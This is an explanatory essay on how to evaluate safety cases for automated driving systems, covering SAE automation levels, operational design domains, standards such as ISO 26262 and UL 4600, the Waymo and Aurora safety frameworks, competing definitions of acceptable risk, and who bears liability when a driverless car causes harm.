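# Judging a self-driving safety case, and what it is worth without legal liability

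## What self-driving systems, safety cases and liability are

A self-driving safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an automated driving system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that develops the system usually writes the case and relies on it when deciding whether to put vehicles on public roads with no human driver. Regulators in some places ask to see it. The public usually sees only a safety case framework, which outlines the claims the company says its case must support, without the evidence. A safety case is partly a prediction about crashes, and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, determines who must pay if that prediction is wrong.

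### The driving stack

Engineers call the layers of sensors, computers and software that drive the vehicle a driving stack. Cameras, and on many vehicles radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), record the surroundings many times a second. Perception software turns those recordings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead in the cycle lane, moving at 15 km/h. Prediction software estimates where each object could go over the next few seconds. Planning software then selects a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error at one stage carries into the later ones. If the perception software labels the cyclist as a parked bicycle, the prediction software will predict that she stays still, and the planning software may plan a turn across her path.

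Driverless fleets also employ people who assist or drive the cars remotely. The field's standard vocabulary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), separates remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant supplies information or advice, while the automated driving system still does all of the driving. In one published example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, which SAE International does not count as driving automation. Knowing which of the two a company uses, and how often, helps in judging its safety case. Remote assistants are part of the system whose safety is in question, whether they get a car out of trouble or make a mistake, such as taking a rock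 for a bag.

In an end-to-end design, one large neural network replaces most of these layers. Developers train it on recordings of driving to turn sensor data into a planned path. They do not have to write rules for every situation, and the design avoids losing information between layers. However, faults are harder to trace and fix. With a layered stack, a tester can open the list of objects, see that a cyclist is missing and send the fault to the perception team. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list, and if it does, the list may not be what determined the path. Engineers also cannot easily correct one behaviour in isolation, because retraining the network may alter others. Many real designs fall between the two, with a learned model inside a shell of conventional checks.

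This change complicates safety work. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that these systems rely on probabilistic reasoning, that no test programme can cover everything they will meet, and that the causes of a hazard are often indirect. They add that developers cannot easily justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because no validated standards for it exist yet.

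### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving the human and the system each do. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. Both levels count as driver assistance, and a human must watch the road and supervise at all times. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on, and is called an automated driving system. A Level 3 system still needs a human who is ready to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after alerting that person. A Level 4 system must drive without human help, but only within set conditions. A Level 5 system must do so in any road situation a human driver could handle, and no system had reached that level as of late 2025.

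The manufacturer assigns a level according to the roles it designed the system and the human to play. People often read the level as a grade, but it doesn't measure how well the system drives, and observers can't determine it by watching the car on the road. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver, however well the car is doing, and a Level 4 system that crashed every week would still be Level 4. Each level applies to a feature rather than a vehicle, so the same car may offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in freeway traffic jams. Product names are not a reliable guide to the level, since Tesla has sold a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving.

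A Level 4 claim means very little until the company states the operating domain (standards call it the "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, places, weather and times for which it designed the system. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away. A company can make a system safer just by narrowing the domain. This is legitimate as long as nobody quotes the result as if it held everywhere.

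The domain's limits are clear on paper but often blurred on the road. For example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short stretch of faded paint by using its map or following the car ahead, and ask the human to take over only if the lines stay missing. So besides driving well inside its domain, the system has to detect that it is leaving while there is still time to respond.

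When that happens, or when a part fails, a Level 4 system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull on to the shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, or it may stop in its lane. Some risk remains, because another car can hit a vehicle stopped in a live lane, and the stopped vehicle can hold up an ambulance. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, called on developers to fix the problems that had led their cars to interfere with first responders. Morrison remarked in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive the vehicles away.

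### The parties

A software supplier develops the automated driving system. A vehicle maker builds the car and installs the system. A fleet operator checks that each car is ready, sends it out, provides the remote assistants, arranges repairs and answers to the police after an incident. The car's owner may be the operator, a leasing firm or a private person. One company can fill several of these roles, so a reader should find out early which company wrote the safety case and whose work it covers.

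The passenger has no role in the driving, and neither does someone in the driver's seat while a Level 4 feature is engaged. The insurer prices the risk and pays claims. Other road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, bear much of the risk without having bought a ride or agreed to anything. The definition of a road user is not fully settled. In May 2026, experts drafting United Nations rules considered a proposal to include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

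When several companies divide the work on a self-driving system, each knows only part of it. A dirty camera may be the fault of the maker who placed it badly, the operator who did not clean it, or the supplier whose software did not detect the dirt. A safety case that covers only the software will miss the bad placement and the lack of cleaning.

### What a safety case is

The best-known definition of a safety case comes from British defence regulation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. A safety case consists of claims, argument and evidence.

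Suppose a company claims that its car yields to cyclists when it turns right. Its evidence might be several thousand simulated turns, a few hundred on a test track, and logs from drives on public roads with a human supervisor on board. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. It covers why the cyclists in the tests resemble the ones the car will meet, why the simulator reproduces low sun and rain well enough, and why success in all these runs leaves a risk small enough to accept. How small the risk must be is a separate dispute. A gap in the argument can make good evidence worthless. If no test included a cyclist towing a child trailer, safety engineers would call that omission a defeater, a specific reason why the claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it.

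The UK Ministry of Defence also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises it. The case is the whole body of material, which can include test results, analysis, operating history and expert judgement, and need not be kept in one place. Work on the case begins while the system is still a concept and continues after it enters service, when new reports should give the rate of safety-relevant events and any remedy. A document on a company's website is therefore a summary at best, and it describes the system as it was on one date.

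### Where the practice came from

Safety cases grew out of disasters in British industry, among them the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974. The offshore industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The Cullen Inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was for regulation to require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation, and that a British offshore safety case regime followed.

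These industries already had safety rules, but according to *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), the rules were often prescriptive codes, which tell an operator what to install and how to maintain it. An operator can comply fully with such a code and still run a dangerous platform, if the danger lies in how the parts work together or in something the code's writers didn't anticipate. The safety case instead required the operator to explain why its particular installation was safe. Defence regulators use safety cases in much the same way for military equipment, where the case contains the documents that a project submits for approval.

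Carmakers adopted the safety case for different reasons. Vehicle rules had long tested equipment, such as brakes and mirrors, while a licensing office tested the driver, so neither tested how a car drives itself. The human driving test doesn't transfer well to software either. An examiner who watches a teenager park and merge can assume the teenager also knows what a ball rolling into the street may mean, but can't assume the same of software. The main car standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions but, as Chen and colleagues note, does not address a system that works exactly as its engineers built it and still misjudges the road. With no accepted test of driving competence to pass, developers needed another way to justify a release, so they borrowed the safety case.

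The United States still has that gap. According to Claims Journal, in July 2026 NHTSA was still planning to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle should have and how to test them. It hoped to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term. Morrison said he wanted a standard objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its vehicle meets it.

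In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules call for audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft already required manufacturers to submit a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Session reports at GlobalAutoRegs show that the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum in March that the rules rely more on such material than on strict tests with a pass mark. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, but someone has to judge the argument, and two competent readers may disagree.

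### Who pays when a driverless car hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car on a paid trip turns right across a cycle lane, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. She has medical bills and loses three months' wages. There are several legal ways to recover the money, and where the crash happened determines which ones she can use.

Negligence is legal fault for failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that somebody was careless. For example, the fleet operator might have sent the car out after its own checks had flagged a dirty camera, or the software supplier might have skipped the cyclist tests before an update. If everyone took reasonable care and the car hit her anyway, her claim fails.

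Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm that a defective product causes. The cyclist often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the car was defective. With a learned driving model, that probably means expert witnesses and a dispute over data the company holds. Courts may also ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, so the company's choices can still matter.

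Under strict liability, a party is responsible for harm without proof that it was careless. In the simplest version, a cyclist shows that a self-driving car hit her and that she was hurt, and the responsible party pays. Lawyers often call product liability strict too, which can mislead, because she must still prove that the product was defective.

Insurance determines who pays the victim, which is a separate question from who was at fault. The operator's insurer may pay the cyclist within weeks, then spend years trying to recover the money from the software supplier. A company can also promise in advance to pay for crashes that its system causes. In discussions of self-driving cars, "accepting liability" usually means such a promise, and its value depends on the exceptions it contains.

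If the same car had been running a driver-assistance system, the cyclist would most likely have sued the person behind the wheel first. The automation level a manufacturer chooses can therefore influence who gets sued first, although SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may mean different things in law and in engineering.

Someone who reads the company's safety case before any such crash has to decide whether it shows that the car is safe, and whether it matters who pays if it is wrong. A company's willingness to accept liability can differ from the strength of its evidence. It may refuse liability on its lawyers' advice despite having excellent evidence, or accept liability with thin evidence because compensating a few people for broken legs would cost less than a year's delay.

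## Pinning down what the company means by safe

Every car on a public road carries some risk, so a company that calls its automated driving system safe has decided how much risk to accept. Engineers call this limit an acceptance criterion, a threshold that a measure of risk or performance must meet before release. Companies and regulators set different criteria, and the same car can pass one and fail another. UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, leaves the choice largely to the company. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that under this standard a risk is acceptable if it meets the level set in the safety case. A reader therefore has to find the criterion before weighing the evidence.

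### Absence of unreasonable risk

Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, the standard for electronic malfunctions, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. The company decides first, when it releases the system. In the United States, NHTSA may revisit that decision later, because it can require a recall over a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

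Recalls usually concern a specific fault. Koopman observes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a car can therefore stay on the road despite crashing more than others if nobody can identify the cause. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old, missing subtle warnings and relying on quick reactions. The roads might become much more dangerous, yet regulators would find no defect that justified a recall. Recalls work better against a single dangerous behavior. If robotaxis drive into flood water, a regulator can demand a fix no matter how good the fleet's average safety record is.

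### How Waymo applies it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published an unusually detailed account of how it applies this definition, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023). The paper starts by dividing hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other people. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

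For driving behaviour, they argue that a set of acceptance criteria should cover five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one that somebody else started
- which ability is at stake: obeying traffic rules, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun
- whether the car is working normally or some part has failed
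- whether the criterion applies to single events or to rates over many miles

These dimensions help a reader look for gaps. For example, a company that tests only how its cars respond to other people's mistakes would miss the danger of a car turning right across a cyclist's path, because there the car starts the conflict. The last dimension matters because a car with a good average record can still make a terrible decision in one situation, and handling a few situations well is little evidence of a good average.

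*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a later Waymo paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), lists twelve criteria for release. Six mainly concern driving. For one of these, engineers test the system in conflicts that other road users start and compare it with a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the road. For another, they predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare those rates with a human benchmark. The other four cover traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and riders, situations that could cause serious injury, and improper stops, including those where staff have to retrieve the car. The remaining six criteria mainly concern the company's own work: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks that the system meets its requirements, the handling of software bugs, the tracking of unresolved risks, and monitoring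 in service.

The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they give one threshold for high-severity situations only as "X%". No criterion formally outranks the others. Waymo combines all twelve in what the paper calls a "qualitative aggregation". A single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

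The specialists who run each method recommend targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. All of these people work inside the company. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to change after the results are known, but an outsider can't confirm what they were. The criteria therefore show that Waymo examines sensible things, but not what result would have stopped a release. Other developers may use quite different criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a system is ready.

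### Safer than the average human driver

In public, companies often make the simpler claim that their cars cause less harm per mile than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated cars. Koopman and Widen note that Waymo's public messages mainly promote the comparison with human drivers, although its release decisions formally use absence of unreasonable risk. A reader may therefore see evidence of a positive risk balance alongside a safety case built on absence of unreasonable risk.

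Which vehicles the comparison allows on to the road depends on which human driving the baseline includes. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, as well as old cars, snow and unlit country roads. A new robotaxi on dry city streets could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person in the same car on the same streets. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

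They also describe what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose human-driven older cars without automatic emergency braking have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and human-driven newer cars with it have 80. If a company adds its automated driving system to the newer cars and the figure rises to 90, it can truthfully advertise 10% fewer fatal crashes than the older cars, even though the system made the newer ones more dangerous. The fair comparison is with a human driving the same vehicle on the same roads in the same conditions.

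People also disagree about how much safer than a human driver the system should be. A 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people might tolerate a system four or five times as safe, but that broad acceptance might require a hundredfold improvement. Survey answers about an unfamiliar technology are weak evidence of what people will accept on their own street, but they suggest that "slightly better than average" may not satisfy the public.

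### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a more demanding human benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer.

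The government published a draft in June 2026. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), recalls three options that the Law Commissions, Britain's official law reform bodies, had considered earlier:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

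Everyone who answered the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. A standard based on fault would allow a car that never causes a crash but does little to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The average-driver standard has the weaknesses already described.

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department reasons that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or careless. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that inventing one could add requirements beyond the United Nations regulation, whose draft also uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard. The extra work could delay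 the vehicles' introduction and any reduction in deaths they bring. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Members of the public in six workshops gave it moderate support, but often found the phrase ambiguous.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle meets such a figure. Collision rates vary between types of road, local police records are not always reliable, and crash figures arrive only after ministers have decided. Instead, the draft contains ten principles about behaviour. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, controlling the vehicle, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather, driving predictably, and staying within the system's design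 limits. Any human data a company uses for comparison should come from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

This approach assumes, as the department openly states, that vehicles which show careful and competent behaviour will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The human driving test relies on a similar inference, but the inference is weaker for software, which may handle every tested junction well and fail at one that looks slightly different. The Act partly addresses this risk by requiring ministers to assess the vehicles' performance every year after release.

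The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its own response by early December, so the wording may still change.

### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should do at least as well as human drivers overall, but they deny that this is enough. They ask readers to imagine a technology that halves total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. The added risk would fall on people who may never ride in the cars.

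Koopman and Widen propose to redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. A car that fails any of them is not acceptably safe, however well it does on the others. They would also widen the meaning of loss to include, for example, the delay to a fire engine when a robotaxi stops in a lane. That delay may not count as harm under ISO 26262, which defines harm as physical injury to people. Waymo's criterion on improper stops partly answers this objection, since it covers delays to other vehicles.

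Koopman and Widen also make compliance with traffic law a constraint. They discuss a recall of a Tesla system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They expect people would object to a machine that breaks the law by design, even if a study found that rolling stops prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce total harm. But compliance alone is a poor criterion, because a car could comply and still enter a junction on a green light without trying to avoid a driver running the red. Applied rigidly, the criterion could also reject a car that crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through. Koopman would therefore allow exceptions that a reasonable human driver would make.

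The constraint against shifting risk protects people such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and road workers. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The British draft is looser and tells companies to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Koopman would forbid a "substantive" increase. These qualifiers matter because a company that compares enough groups will probably find one whose crash rate rose by chance, which would violate a strict ban. A usable criterion has to name the groups in advance and state how large an increase would violate it.

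### One system under six criteria

Suppose human drivers in one region kill 100 people a year: 70 people in vehicles, 20 pedestrians and 10 cyclists. An automated driving system that drove the same miles would kill 80: 40 people in vehicles, 30 pedestrians and 10 cyclists. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. If all the human drivers had been careful and competent, they would have killed only 60 people. These numbers are invented and stand for true long-run rates, so none of the differences are due to chance.

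| Acceptance criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than average human drivers | Pass | 80 deaths against 100 |
| As safe as careful and competent drivers, judged by deaths | Fail | 80 deaths against 60 |
| Careful and competent behaviour, judged by tests before release | Uncertain | Passes if the tests miss whatever endangers pedestrians |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Uncertain | Likely to fail if the extra deaths share a fault that engineers can fix |
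| Compliance with traffic law | Uncertain | Death totals do not show whether the car broke the law |
| No added risk for vulnerable groups | Fail | 30 pedestrian deaths against 20 |

The company could truthfully announce that its system would save 20 lives a year. British ministers might authorise the same system and discover the problem in their annual review. The result under the "absence of unreasonable risk" standard depends most on judgement, because the company decides how much weight to give the pedestrians. If the 30 deaths had nothing obvious in common, a regulator that looks for specific defects might not act either.

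### The cost of waiting

A serious objection to these extra conditions is that human drivers keep killing people while regulators and companies wait for a better system. In the example, each year of delay means 20 more deaths overall, with 30 more people dying in vehicles and 10 fewer on foot.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled this trade-off for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10% better than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waiting did about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers considered implausible.

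The model's results depend on the cars really being 10% better, which a company has great difficulty establishing at launch. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, and a new system will have driven far fewer miles than that. If the company is wrong, releasing the cars early causes deaths instead of preventing them. Koopman and Widen also object that people on the road today would bear the risk of an immature system, without having agreed to it, for the benefit of people on the road later.

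The two sides partly agree. Koopman writes that once a system does better than human drivers on average, waiting for a still better average is no reason to hold it back. They still disagree about whether harm to a particular group should delay a system that saves lives overall. The case for release is strongest when a fix would take years and nothing can limit the harm in the meantime, and much weaker when the company has an easier remedy. If most of the extra pedestrian deaths in the example happened on unlit roads at night, the company could release the system for daytime use only and keep much of the benefit while its engineers worked on the fault.

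### Reading the claim exactly

The restrictions on a release also limit what the company can claim. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo approves a particular configuration of hardware and software, on a particular vehicle, for a particular use. Its Safety Board can also limit the total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, and introduce a release gradually. The safety case they described in 2023 covers the driverless taxi service, but not goods delivery or test drives with a human specialist on board.

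Official approvals can be equally specific. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an operating domain on 21 November 2025, and attached a map of it. The filing also names the approved vehicle platform. A claim such as "our cars are safer than human drivers" omits all of these limits.

Koopman warns that every new vehicle, software update or area of operation can make past crash figures a poorer guide to the future. Suppose a company advertises 50 million driverless miles. Perhaps 30 million came from its current vehicle model, 5 million from that model with the current software, and 1 million from that same combination in the city where it has just launched. Only that last 1 million miles is direct evidence about the current cars in the new city. Human drivers in America average about one death per 74 million miles, so even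 if the cars had caused no deaths, we could learn almost nothing about their risk of fatal crashes from 1 million miles.

Limiting a safety claim to one operating domain can also make it look stronger than it is. Koopman and Widen object to defining safety only for a given environment, since the car may end up outside it. If the company claims its car is safe in dry weather, the safety case must also cover what the car does when a storm starts mid-trip.

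The other 49 million miles still have some value. Waymo uses data from earlier configurations when they behave like the current one in the ways that matter, and any developer that updates its software often will have to do something like this. But the safety case has to include evidence that the old and new versions are similar in those ways.

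## Following the argument and looking for its gaps

The claim that miles driven on old software still count for the new version is one of many in a safety case. Aurora (2022), an American developer of self-driving trucks, counted almost 500 claims in its case for driving on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. Few readers could check them all, but the claims form a tree, so a reader can follow one branch from the top claim down to the evidence and look for gaps in the argument.

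### Claims, strategies and evidence

The tree starts with a broad claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe on this route". No single test could establish that, so engineers keep dividing it into subclaims until each is narrow enough for a test report or an inspection record to support directly. The reasoning behind a division is called a strategy. For example, a company may argue hazard by hazard, or separate normal driving from driving with a broken part. The context specifies which truck, roads and weather the claims cover. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, such as that road crews put out their cones in the standard pattern.

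Many safety engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims appear as rectangles ("goals"), strategies as parallelograms, and evidence as circles ("solutions"). A small diamond under a goal means nobody has developed that part of the argument yet, so the diamonds are a good first thing to look for if you get to see a real diagram.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about automated trucks that drive between freight depots and whose operating domain excludes heavy snow. The goal is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves that domain. The starting template supported this goal with two subclaims: the truck measures conditions such as snowfall correctly, and it correctly concludes from them that it has left the domain. Both could be true of a truck that detects heavy snow and keeps driving. The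 paper therefore adds a subclaim that the truck then carries out the manoeuvre that brings it to a stable stop. Gaps like this are easy to overlook because every subclaim may be true. To find them, a reader can assume that all the subclaims hold and ask whether the claim they support could still be false.

Even a complete set of subclaims rarely amounts to proof. Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that these arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. So a reader has to check both whether the evidence is true and whether, if true, it is strong enough. The notation doesn't help much with either. Chen and colleagues point out that GSN offers limited guidance on whether evidence is sufficient, and that companies sometimes draw the diagram only afterwards, to document decisions already made.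 Some researchers try to calculate a confidence figure for a whole argument, but a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice.

### What the standards require

To deal with malfunctions, ISO 26262 requires engineers to list possible failures, estimate the risk of each, set safety goals and show that the design meets them. It also requires a safety case that compiles the documents from this work. Loba and colleagues, some of whom work in the vehicle industry, report that carmakers widely treat the safety case as a task to finish at the end.

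ISO 21448 covers failures that happen without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 leaves out. For example, a truck might misread traffic cones and drive into a closed lane. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", the situations that bring out such behaviour, and sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the system can handle them. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) classes passing a broken-down vehicle on the shoulder as known and safe. Ice is known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. A helicopter landing on the highway might be unforeseen and still safe, because the software can track and avoid objects it cannot identify. The worst situations are both unforeseen and unsafe. Aurora imagines a developer who has never thought of trucks that carry wind-turbine blades, and whose system therefore tracks them badly. Brainstorming, simulation and road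 tests turn up some of these situations, but engineers cannot tell from the number found how many remain.

A newer document from ISO, the international standards body, covers the whole driving system at Levels 3 and 4, from design through testing to monitoring in service. Under ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), the company defines its own risk acceptance criteria. The document also includes clauses on the system's external dependencies. Its reach is limited for now because ISO exempted any system already in operation or under development when the document came out in April 2025. By that December, ISO had marked it for revision.

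UL 4600, published by the American organisation UL, is by contrast a standard for judging the safety case itself. It prescribes the topics that a case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and maintenance, and requires a few specific documents, such as a hazard log, but no particular design process. Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that companies may build whatever vehicle they like but may not describe its safety however they like. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over standards like ISO 26262, which most teams will also use. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, likewise regard ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for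 Levels 3 to 5, and combine the newer UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the company chooses its own. The scope text of the standard, titled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and states that design teams are expected to add to its lists. Conformity is good evidence that a company has considered the right topics and organised its argument properly, but not that its vehicles rarely crash.

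### Aurora's published framework

According to Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*, the company used its safety case framework to validate its decision to launch driverless trucks in April 2025. Aurora has published the top four levels. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and five branches support it:

- G1, Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation
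- G2, Fail-safe: the vehicle is acceptably safe when something breaks
- G3, Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves all identified safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk
- G4, Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events
- G5, Trustworthy: the company itself is trustworthy

Three of the branches repeat the words "acceptably safe", so dividing the top claim has not defined the term. A reader would have to find the threshold lower down. The word "identified" in G3 leaves a gap, because a company could resolve every identified issue by identifying very few. A lower claim, G3.1, which Aurora (2021) gave as an example, partly protects against this. It states that the company measures and analyses safety performance indicators, which are quantities that can show during service that a claim no longer holds. Aurora's report mentions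 hard braking. One hard stop may have prevented a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed.

Further down, the claims become concrete. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) quotes claim G1.4.1.4.2, which says that only qualified vehicle operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. That claim doesn't apply to a truck without an operator, so Aurora removes it from the driverless case. Aurora calls this tailoring, and it produced a case of about 200 claims for supervised driving on public roads and one of almost 500 for driverless operation. The supervised case has claims about hiring and training operators, while the driverless one has claims about reaching a minimal risk condition, because nobody on board can intervene. When a company announces a completed safety case, it is therefore worth asking whether it covers supervised or driverless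 operation. Aurora had completed several for supervised trucks before it finished its first driverless case.

Aurora divides its evidence into product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that the team produced those results with enough rigour and independence. A claim needs both, because perfect test scores mean little if the engineers adjusted the software until it passed that particular test.

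Some of the wording is deliberately vague. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain that Aurora, their employer, chose flexible language so that it wouldn't have to redo the argument whenever a standard changed. One claim under G5 is that "prevailing industry best practices and standards are reviewed and adherence documented", with no standards named. This is sensible for the people who maintain the document, but the claim could be true of a company that follows three standards or twenty, and an outsider would need the evidence to tell which.

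Aurora also speaks of "closing" claims, and a safety case can be closed even if the system failed some tests. According to its 2025 report, when the system fails to meet a requirement in testing, the company identifies and discusses the risk, then resolves it, reduces it, or has its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accept it. Every large engineering project accepts some risks, but a reader should ask for a list of the ones Aurora has accepted.

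### The Open Autonomy framework

Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh safety firm that had earlier reviewed Uber's framework. Their framework is a template for any developer, and they published nine levels of it. It has three pillars, each a claim about the organisations behind the vehicle. "Live It Right" is the claim that they have sound safety management and safety culture, "Engineer It Right" that they designed and tested the vehicle rigorously against known hazards, and "Operate It Right" that they keep it safe in service. Wagner and Carlan map Aurora's Proficient, Fail-safe and Resilient branches to engineering, Continuously improving to operation, and Trustworthy to the organisation.

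The two frameworks therefore cover mostly the same topics, although the Open Autonomy template has no branch for cybersecurity, which Aurora places mainly under Resilient. Wagner and Carlan explain in more detail how a company would find out that it was wrong. They attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Crashes, near misses and traffic violations measure the risk directly, but they take many miles to accumulate. Sensor faults and perception errors appear sooner and may predict trouble. Engineers also draw fault trees, which show how combinations of causes lead to a hazard, and assign each cause an expected rate. If trucks overlook cones more often in service than the tree predicted, the risk estimate based on the tree is also wrong, and the company may have to ground the fleet while it investigates.

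The framework also shows how much a launch decision relies on prediction. Wagner and Carlan propose that a company base the decision on testing, engineering rigour, feedback from service and safety culture taken together, an approach they call positive trust balance. They do not expect the company to prove statistically, before release, that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. They want every indicator within its limit at launch, but acknowledge that confidence in the indicators will still be low because the fleet will have produced too little data. They also warn companies against setting low standards for launch because they expect later updates to fix the bugs.

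### A worked example: road works

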